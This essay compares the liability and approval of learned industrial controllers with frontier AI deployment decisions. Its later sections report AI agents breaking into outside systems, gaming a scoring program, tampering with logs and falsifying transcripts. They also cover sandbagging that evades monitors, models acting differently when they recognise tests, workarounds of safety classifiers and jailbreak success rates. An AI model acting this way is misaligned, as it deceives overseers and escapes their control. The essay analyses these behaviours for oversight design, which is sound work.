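Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. A file of several million parameters would hardly meet that requirement, but test results and a replay of the incident might.

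The other is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
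| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and was within the manufacturer's control. A supplier that can still update a controller therefore remains responsible for its updates and for any failure to provide necessary safety updates.

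The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a grid company cannot use it to recover the cost of a burnt-out transformer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it also does not compensate a customer for money lost without any such damage. The right to claim normally ends after ten years, though a substantial modification starts a new period. Ten years is short for equipment that may stay in a substation for thirty.

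#### Defects that nobody could have found

A supplier can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Countries may drop this "development risk" defence. Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany, the Netherlands and at least seven others have chosen to keep it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's survey updated in August 2026.

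Whether the supplier of a learned model is liable may depend on how the court describes the defect. If the court describes it as one particular misreading among trillions of possible inputs, the supplier can argue that no known method would have found it. That argument is harder to make if the defect is the model's tendency to fail on unfamiliar inputs, which engineers have known about for years. Treating the tendency as the defect seems more natural, because a supplier that knows its model will sometimes fail can limit the damage without knowing when.

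### Which countries have adopted it

The Directive takes effect through national laws, due by 9 December 2026. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Germany has since become at least the fourth. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Where a country is late, claimants generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company and must rely on the old national law.

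The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against companies that use AI. It would have helped people harmed by a grid company's careless use of a sound controller, a case the product rules do not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

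### American law and the limits on what utilities owe

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Claimants can demand extensive documents from defendants, but they have no general equivalent of the EU's presumptions. In many states, a claimant who challenges a product's design must show that a safer alternative was feasible. Courts also disagree on whether software alone is a product.

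Claims against the utility are also hard to win because many American utilities operate under tariffs (terms of service approved by a state regulator) that exclude or cap liability for power cuts unless the company was grossly negligent. After the 1977 New York blackout, a jury found Consolidated Edison grossly negligent, and a grocery chain recovered its losses. But courts have added their own limits. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against the utility by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase during the blackout. The landlord, not the tenant, was the customer for the electricity on the stairs, and the court feared that a wider duty would expose the utility to unlimited claims.

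In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits. California courts, by contrast, can make a utility pay for property damage from fires its equipment starts, even if the utility wasn't negligent. European countries limit utilities' liability too. Germany, for example, caps a local network company's liability for property damage from a supply interruption at €5,000 per customer, unless the company acted with intent or gross negligence.

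These limits keep electricity affordable, but they weaken a utility's financial reason to prevent blackouts. They may also lead claimants to sue the controller's supplier instead, because a utility's tariff does not usually protect other firms.

### A worked case: a substation trips a week after retraining

A grid company in an EU country that has adopted the Directive buys a learned controller in 2027. One Tuesday the supplier retrains it remotely. The following week it disconnects a healthy substation, and 20,000 households lose power for five hours. The control-room screen had shown the planned action for 40 seconds with a "cancel" button, which the operator did not press. (All the details are invented.)

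#### Who pays

The injured patient can claim compensation from the supplier. Disconnecting a healthy substation looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court may well presume a defect. The supplier cannot argue that the fault arose after the sale, because it controlled the update.

The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the operator for not cancelling. Under the Directive, neither someone else's act or omission nor any clause in the supplier's contract with the grid company reduces the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

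If each household loses €60 of food from its freezer, the total is €1.2 million. The old directive excluded property claims below €500. Under the new one, each household can claim, and someone can bring the claims on behalf of many households. A supermarket that loses €50,000 of stock cannot claim under the new directive, because the stock is business property. It has to sue under other law, where limits on the grid company's liability may apply.

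The grid company and the supplier then settle between themselves how much each finally pays. If both are liable for the same damage under the Directive, whichever one pays can seek a contribution from the other. Whether the grid company can recover its own losses from the supplier depends on their contract.

#### Who gets penalised

The regulator would first ask whether the grid company had tested the new version, limited what the controller could disconnect and trained its staff. On the North American grid, if the controller counted as a remedial action scheme and nobody had reviewed the retrained version, the company might be in breach before anyone knew why the substation tripped.

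The operator's liability depends on whether those 40 seconds gave them a real chance to intervene. In Britain, employees have a legal duty to take reasonable care for people whom their work affects, and a court can imprison someone who breaches it. But an operator who trusted a screen with no independent readings, or who was dealing with a hundred alarms, may have acted reasonably. Automation bias also makes an operator's failure to cancel foreseeable, so the company should have designed for it. The Carmont investigators counted the lack of comprehensive training for route control staff in analysing weather forecasts as one of Network Rail's failings. An employer is usually liable for compensation when its employees' negligence at work causes harm.

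#### What evidence decides it

The event recording matters most, because engineers can use it to run the old and new versions on the same inputs.

| What the records show | What probably follows |
|---|---|
| Only the new version trips the substation | The update introduced the fault, and the supplier has to explain why its tests missed it |
| Both versions trip it | The fault is older than the update, but the supplier is still likely to be liable |
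| A sensor gave a false reading to which tripping was the correct response | Attention moves to the sensor's maker and the grid company's maintenance |
| The grid company skipped tests that it had agreed to run | The regulator has a stronger case, and the supplier can seek a contribution |
| The operator had clear independent readings, enough time and suitable training | The operator may face discipline |

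If the grid company kept no recording, it may be unable to show that the update was at fault when it tries to recover its costs.

A real power cut in Britain on 9 August 2019 had a similar history. After a lightning strike, the Hornsea One wind farm's output dropped from 799 to 62 megawatts because its turbine controllers reacted incorrectly to changes in voltage. Modelling had already shown problems with the voltage control system at full capacity, but the wind farm's owner had not shared the results with the grid operator. Current News' *Blackout investigation* reported that a software update was due four days later. Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut* says the companies behind Hornsea One and a gas-fired power station that also disconnected each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a redress fund. In the worked case, the supplier's test results from the week of the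 retraining could matter as much as that modelling did.

### Could liability replace prior approval?

Some economists would rather let companies deploy what they like and make them pay for any harm. The company knows its controller better than any regulator does, and a company that expects to pay for every accident has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. EPSF's admission that it lacked expertise in machine learning lends some support to the argument.

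Liability gives a company enough reason to prevent accidents only if the company can pay for the harm. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £1 billion accident, and the company is worth £100 million. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the company can lose at most £100 million, so its expected loss is only £100,000 a year. It would save money on average by going without a safeguard that costs £300,000 a year and removes the risk.

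Those figures are realistic. Buncefield cost more than £1 billion, and compensation claims reportedly exceeded £750 million, according to Process Engineering's *Feeling fines*. A small supplier of control software could not pay a sum like that. Insurance would help, and an insurer might require tests before offering cover, which would amount to private approval. But insurers have little accident data on learned controllers to use in setting premiums. A December 2026 press release aimed at German insurance brokers, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies, though brokers have an interest in selling more cover.

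Liability also takes effect slowly. The court in the stoneblower case imposed its fines more than nine years after the event. A company could retrain a controller hundreds of times in that period.

Liability is still needed when a regulator approves controllers in advance. At Carmont, the contractor did not build the drain to its approved design. An authority that reviews a controller before it enters service cannot watch every later update, so the company needs a continuing reason to check them. The case for having both approval and liability is strong where an accident could kill many people or cost more than the company is worth. For a valve controller behind a reliable interlock, whose mistakes mostly waste the company's own steam, liability and ordinary inspection may be enough.

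### Does uncertain liability keep systems advisory?

The opposite complaint is that companies keep a person in the loop mainly because nobody knows who would pay if the controller acted alone. One bank's contract terms offer some support for this view. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan's terms make the client bear any losses caused by the bank's AI agent. A plant manager offered similar terms for a valve controller would have good reason to limit it to giving advice.

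Yet the grid company and the software supplier can both still be liable when a controller only advises. A grid company that breaches a voltage limit is responsible whether the controller or the operator chose the setting. Advisory software is also a product under the new EU Product Liability Directive, so its supplier can be liable for a dangerous recommendation. Advisory mode changes the operator's position most, because the operator becomes the last person to approve a bad command.

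Companies have also gone ahead without settled law. The controller at Yokkaichi began operating valves in 2022, before the EU had proposed either of its new liability directives and while Japan had only non-binding guidelines. In interviews for those guidelines, plant owners raised concerns about unproven reliability and about having to justify the method to the authorities. Clearer liability rules would not remove those concerns. They would probably matter more in negotiations with suppliers, where a company could agree in advance who pays for a faulty update and who must keep the records that prove the fault.

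## What frontier AI deployment decisions could borrow

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They write text and code, and as agents they also run programs, browse websites and change files. The company that builds one, usually called a laboratory, decides whether to release it and how much it may do without a person's approval. The owner of a process plant has similar freedom over its controllers, but only within binding safety law, whereas a laboratory writes most of its own release rules and can change them.

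### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it judges that it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews reports on the model and its safeguards and then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

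GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet it and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

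Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

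The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the company has promised a delay only in limited circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It argues that if one company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Grid companies seldom face this problem, because the same reliability standards bind all of them.

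### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and does not require anyone to approve the model.

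The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks, and they normally bring in independent evaluators. They can release the model before the Office reaches any conclusions, whereas the owner of a new upper-tier chemical site must wait for the regulator's conclusions before starting. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models, including with fines.

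Both laboratories keep separate compliance documents for these rules. OpenAI (2026) published its own in May and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law.

### Safety cases for frontier models

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a safety case for a frontier model could contain. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

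Inability is the simplest of these to argue. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied it to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer first describes who might attack what, and how. It then chooses test tasks that represent the difficult steps and argues that a model that fails them could not add much to a real attack.

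A developer can no longer make that argument once a model passes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, so OpenAI had to base its case on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sketches how to do this. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much misuse would remain.

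Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, comes close to a safety case. It divides its argument about sabotage by the company's models into numbered claims. One claim covers what to expect based on earlier models and training incentives, and another covers how the current models behave. An outside critic can therefore challenge each claim separately.

### Approval for a stated scope of use

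A railway can approve a signal-reading camera for stated speeds and weather because engineers can list the conditions it will meet and keep the train from running in any others. Millions of users choose a general-purpose model's tasks after its release, so the laboratory cannot test every task beforehand. The same user may have the model translate a letter and then rebuild a company's database.

Laboratories also lack an agreed list of hazards. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy omits them from its table of thresholds, though the company tests for them separately. The EU code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This list is a useful start, but a rail engineer would want to know which output, in which setting, leads to which accident. Without that information, a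 laboratory cannot set a maximum rate for each dangerous error, as EPSF proposed doing for trains.

Laboratories already limit who can use some models and functions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI similarly limits Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to approved users.

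These arrangements list what most users may not do, whereas an infrastructure approval lists what the system may do and excludes everything else. A laboratory could hardly limit ordinary conversation to an approved list without making the product useless, but it could set such a list for the few uses where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Protection independent of the model

An interlock works without understanding the controller because it measures the hazard directly, and excess pressure is dangerous whatever caused it. But a request for an AI model to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, so a safeguard has to infer the user's intent.

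Laboratories therefore use classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. Japan's plant guidelines would give a company no credit for such a classifier, because it is also a learned model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of the company's detectors also read the main model's internal activity. This activity can reveal things the model does not write down, but a detector that reads it is less independent of the model than a separate sensor would be.

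Deliberate misuse is a bigger difference. Pressure in a column does not search for the interlock's weak point, whereas people do look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that used such techniques, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would get through with a probability of:

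1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

This is not the chance of a successful attack, because other safeguards back up the refusals. But attackers can share a method that works, and a block rate measured on known methods may not hold for a new one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

The guard in an AI service has one advantage over a train's brakes in that stopping usually does little harm. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards passed risky queries to an older, less capable model, much as a plant's checker hands a valve back to a conventional controller. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company could therefore tolerate blocking many harmless requests. Interruptions do more harm to a security team during an attack, and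 OpenAI warns that its own checks may interrupt defensive work.

Response speed matters more once a model acts as an agent. In OpenAI's internal system, monitoring software is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. An agent can run a great many commands in that hour. For the public version of Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that stops suspect activity automatically.

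Conventional protection is more promising for limiting what an AI agent does than what it says. If ordinary software gives an agent no internet access and no password for the payroll system, a jailbreak alone does not provide them. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for its riskier research, designed so that a single breach does not open access to the internet or other internal networks. Laboratories could require such limits for every agent with dangerous capabilities and treat classifiers as a second layer. These limits do not help when the information itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon.

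### Authority in reversible steps

Staged autonomy depends on small early steps and a working way to reverse them. OpenAI released Astra in stages, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days of the first organisations. The controller at Yokkaichi proposed settings for about six months before it moved two valves.

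Even a few days of testing can produce many trials. In an invented example, 1,000 testers each give a model 50 tasks a day for four days, and nobody sees a serious failure in the 200,000 tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is probably below one in 67,000. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, there could still be up to 1,500 serious failures daily. Public release would multiply daily use by 2,000, so the laboratory needs intermediate steps or a much stronger safeguard.

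The steps also come in a different order. A plant controller starts with no authority over the plant, whereas a frontier model often starts work inside the laboratory, with access to valuable code, before the public can use it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a model in this position might influence how the company trains its successors and the evidence about their safety. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before internal use. This is the right time for the check because the model does not yet have authority inside the company.

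A laboratory can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. But a laboratory cannot recall a model whose parameters have been published or stolen, and it cannot take back answers that users have already received.

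The two sides also had not agreed beforehand on criteria for the withdrawal. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and noted that the industry had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A laboratory could go further and publish, before release, the score at which it will restrict a model. It could also give each new permission an expiry date, as European grid companies do for new power stations.

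### Evidence tied to a version

Fixed parameters are not enough to identify the system people are using, because a frontier model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, classifiers and permissions, any of which the laboratory can change overnight.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's published report on its tests of the models, handles part of this well. It states which of the two configurations each test used, and most results come from the final version of the model. But a system can still change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% two months after release. The change reduced false alarms, but it also meant that people were using a different system from the one originally tested.

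A new use also needs new evidence. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card on 29 September, according to the card's change log, for "dots", always-on agents built on the same model. OpenAI was right to add it, because an agent that runs continuously has different opportunities to do harm from a model that someone prompts for an hour. A laboratory could give each combination of parameters, tools and safeguards its own version number and state which earlier results still apply to it.

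Laboratories also compare new systems with earlier ones, as railways do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk. But Fable 5 had been generally available for less than four weeks because of the suspension. By September, Anthropic had raised its alignment risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

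When a laboratory assesses a new model by comparing it with an older one, any mistake in the older model's assessment carries over. A model with new dangerous capabilities, such as Astra, has no earlier model to which it can properly be compared. Comparison suits an upgrade that adds little capability, provided that the older model has a long record and the laboratory reviews both models whenever it revises its view of either.

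### Models that recognise a test

Every kind of trial evidence discussed so far is weaker for a frontier model, because the model can sometimes detect from the details of a task that it is being tested, and act differently. A valve controller computes the same setting from the same readings whether or not anyone is testing it.

Anthropic examined internal signals from Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

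If a model can recognise some tests, the evidence from testing could be slightly weaker or worthless, depending on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a random 43% of them. If it passes 300 tests without a failure, only 171 count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. A laboratory can make up for that by running more tests, but recognition is unlikely to be random. Tests of serious misconduct need to offer an unusual opportunity for it, such as an unguarded password, and the model may recognise the test from that opportunity. If it recognises all such tests, the laboratory could not learn from any number of clean results how the model behaves when the opportunity is real.

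A related problem is that a model may deliberately underperform and so look too weak to need safeguards. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected by the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

One response is to gather evidence from real work. OpenAI compared its models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with those checks switched off. Real work looks less like a test, but it gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic, and monitoring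 can miss misbehaviour. A laboratory therefore needs protection that works even if its tests missed the problem.

#### Evidence and safeguards out of the system's reach

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to trick the program that scored them and to tamper with logs. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified.

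AI agents need an event recorder as much as trains do. The recorder, the scoring program and the controls that stop a run must all be kept where the agents cannot write to them. Otherwise the agents may get a good score by tampering with the scoring program. A separate computer that can receive records but not change or delete them would be a reasonable minimum, and human testers should try to break into it before the evaluation starts.

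OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but later models may learn to recognise a test modelled on a well-known incident.

### Independent assessment

A railway's assessor needs competence, access to the evidence and freedom from pressure to approve. Frontier laboratories can supply competence and access more easily than freedom from pressure, because they employ many of the people who understand the models and outside evaluators depend on them for access.

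Outside testing is already common. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested it and asked the company a list of questions about whether the results might be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence in the tests. The assessment therefore relied partly on OpenAI's word. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.

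Anthropic's policy has good rules for choosing reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. But a full outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. European rail law has a similar weakness, since the company making a change decides whether it is significant enough to need an assessor.

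That judgement is already in dispute. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly caused by automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The two figures may not be comparable, because faster research does not necessarily produce equally faster progress. Still, an outsider should decide when a result is this close to the threshold. Mowshowitz also complained that the company had not stated what result would trigger its higher threshold for biological weapons.

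Access after an accident raises the same issue. The investigators of the July incident spent six days at OpenAI without pay. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms of access extremely restrictive and asked for the powers of the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. A law could grant those powers for incidents above a set severity. It could also make assessment compulsory at capability levels that someone other than the laboratory determines. The assessor would not need to approve the model. As on railways, a clear public report on whether the evidence supports the company's claims would be valuable even without approval.

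### A named party that answers for harm

When a learned controller blacks out a town, the grid company answers to its regulator, no matter who wrote the software. But one company may train a frontier model, another may build a product on it, and a third may let its staff connect that product to their email, so each can plausibly blame the others.

Responsibility is clearer inside a laboratory. Anthropic names its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer as responsible, and OpenAI's leadership decides after receiving advice. These arrangements help staff know who made a decision, but they give an injured outsider no legal claim. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than the maximum for a single day's violation of an American grid standard. That penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers that bear the law's main duties.

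Whoever grants an agent a permission should answer for that decision, as the grid company does. The laboratory would stay responsible for its claims about the model and for the updates it makes. This division of responsibility works for a company that lets an agent run its warehouse. It does little about anonymous misuse, where the person at fault may never be found, or about a catastrophe that costs more than the laboratory is worth, so those cases need to be prevented.

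### Approving permissions instead of the whole model

Most of these difficulties become smaller if each approval covers a model in a particular setting with particular permissions, rather than the model for every use. Railway authorities already do the equivalent when they approve a whole vehicle rather than its learned component alone.

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain the software behind its online shop. It could decide on each permission separately:

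| Permission | Harm to consider | Protection outside the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and suggest changes | Staff accept a faulty change | Automatic tests and a reviewer | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch |
| Edit an isolated copy | The agent gets out of the copy | No internet access and no passwords for other systems | Failed attempts by skilled testers to get out |
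| Install changes in the live shop | Customers cannot order, or lose money | Gradual installation and automatic return to the old version | A record from the earlier permissions and a rehearsed return |
| Change its own logs or limits | Nobody can see or stop later errors | The permission does not exist | None would be enough |

The open-ended model now has a bounded job with hazards that the shop's engineers can list, and they can compare it with the way staff install changes today. Even if the model recognises that it is being tested, the isolated copy limits what it can do. If the laboratory supplies a new model, the company can withdraw the third permission and keep the first two while it repeats the tests.

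Permissions that look harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records. With 20 permissions there are over a million combinations (2²⁰), so the company should approve a few fixed sets and refuse all others.

The laboratory would keep some decisions that no customer can make for it. It has to judge whether thieves could steal the model's parameters, what the model may do inside the laboratory, and which dangerous information the model could give to anyone who asks. These decisions still require an assessment of the whole model, which has to rest on weaker evidence than a railway would accept for a signal.
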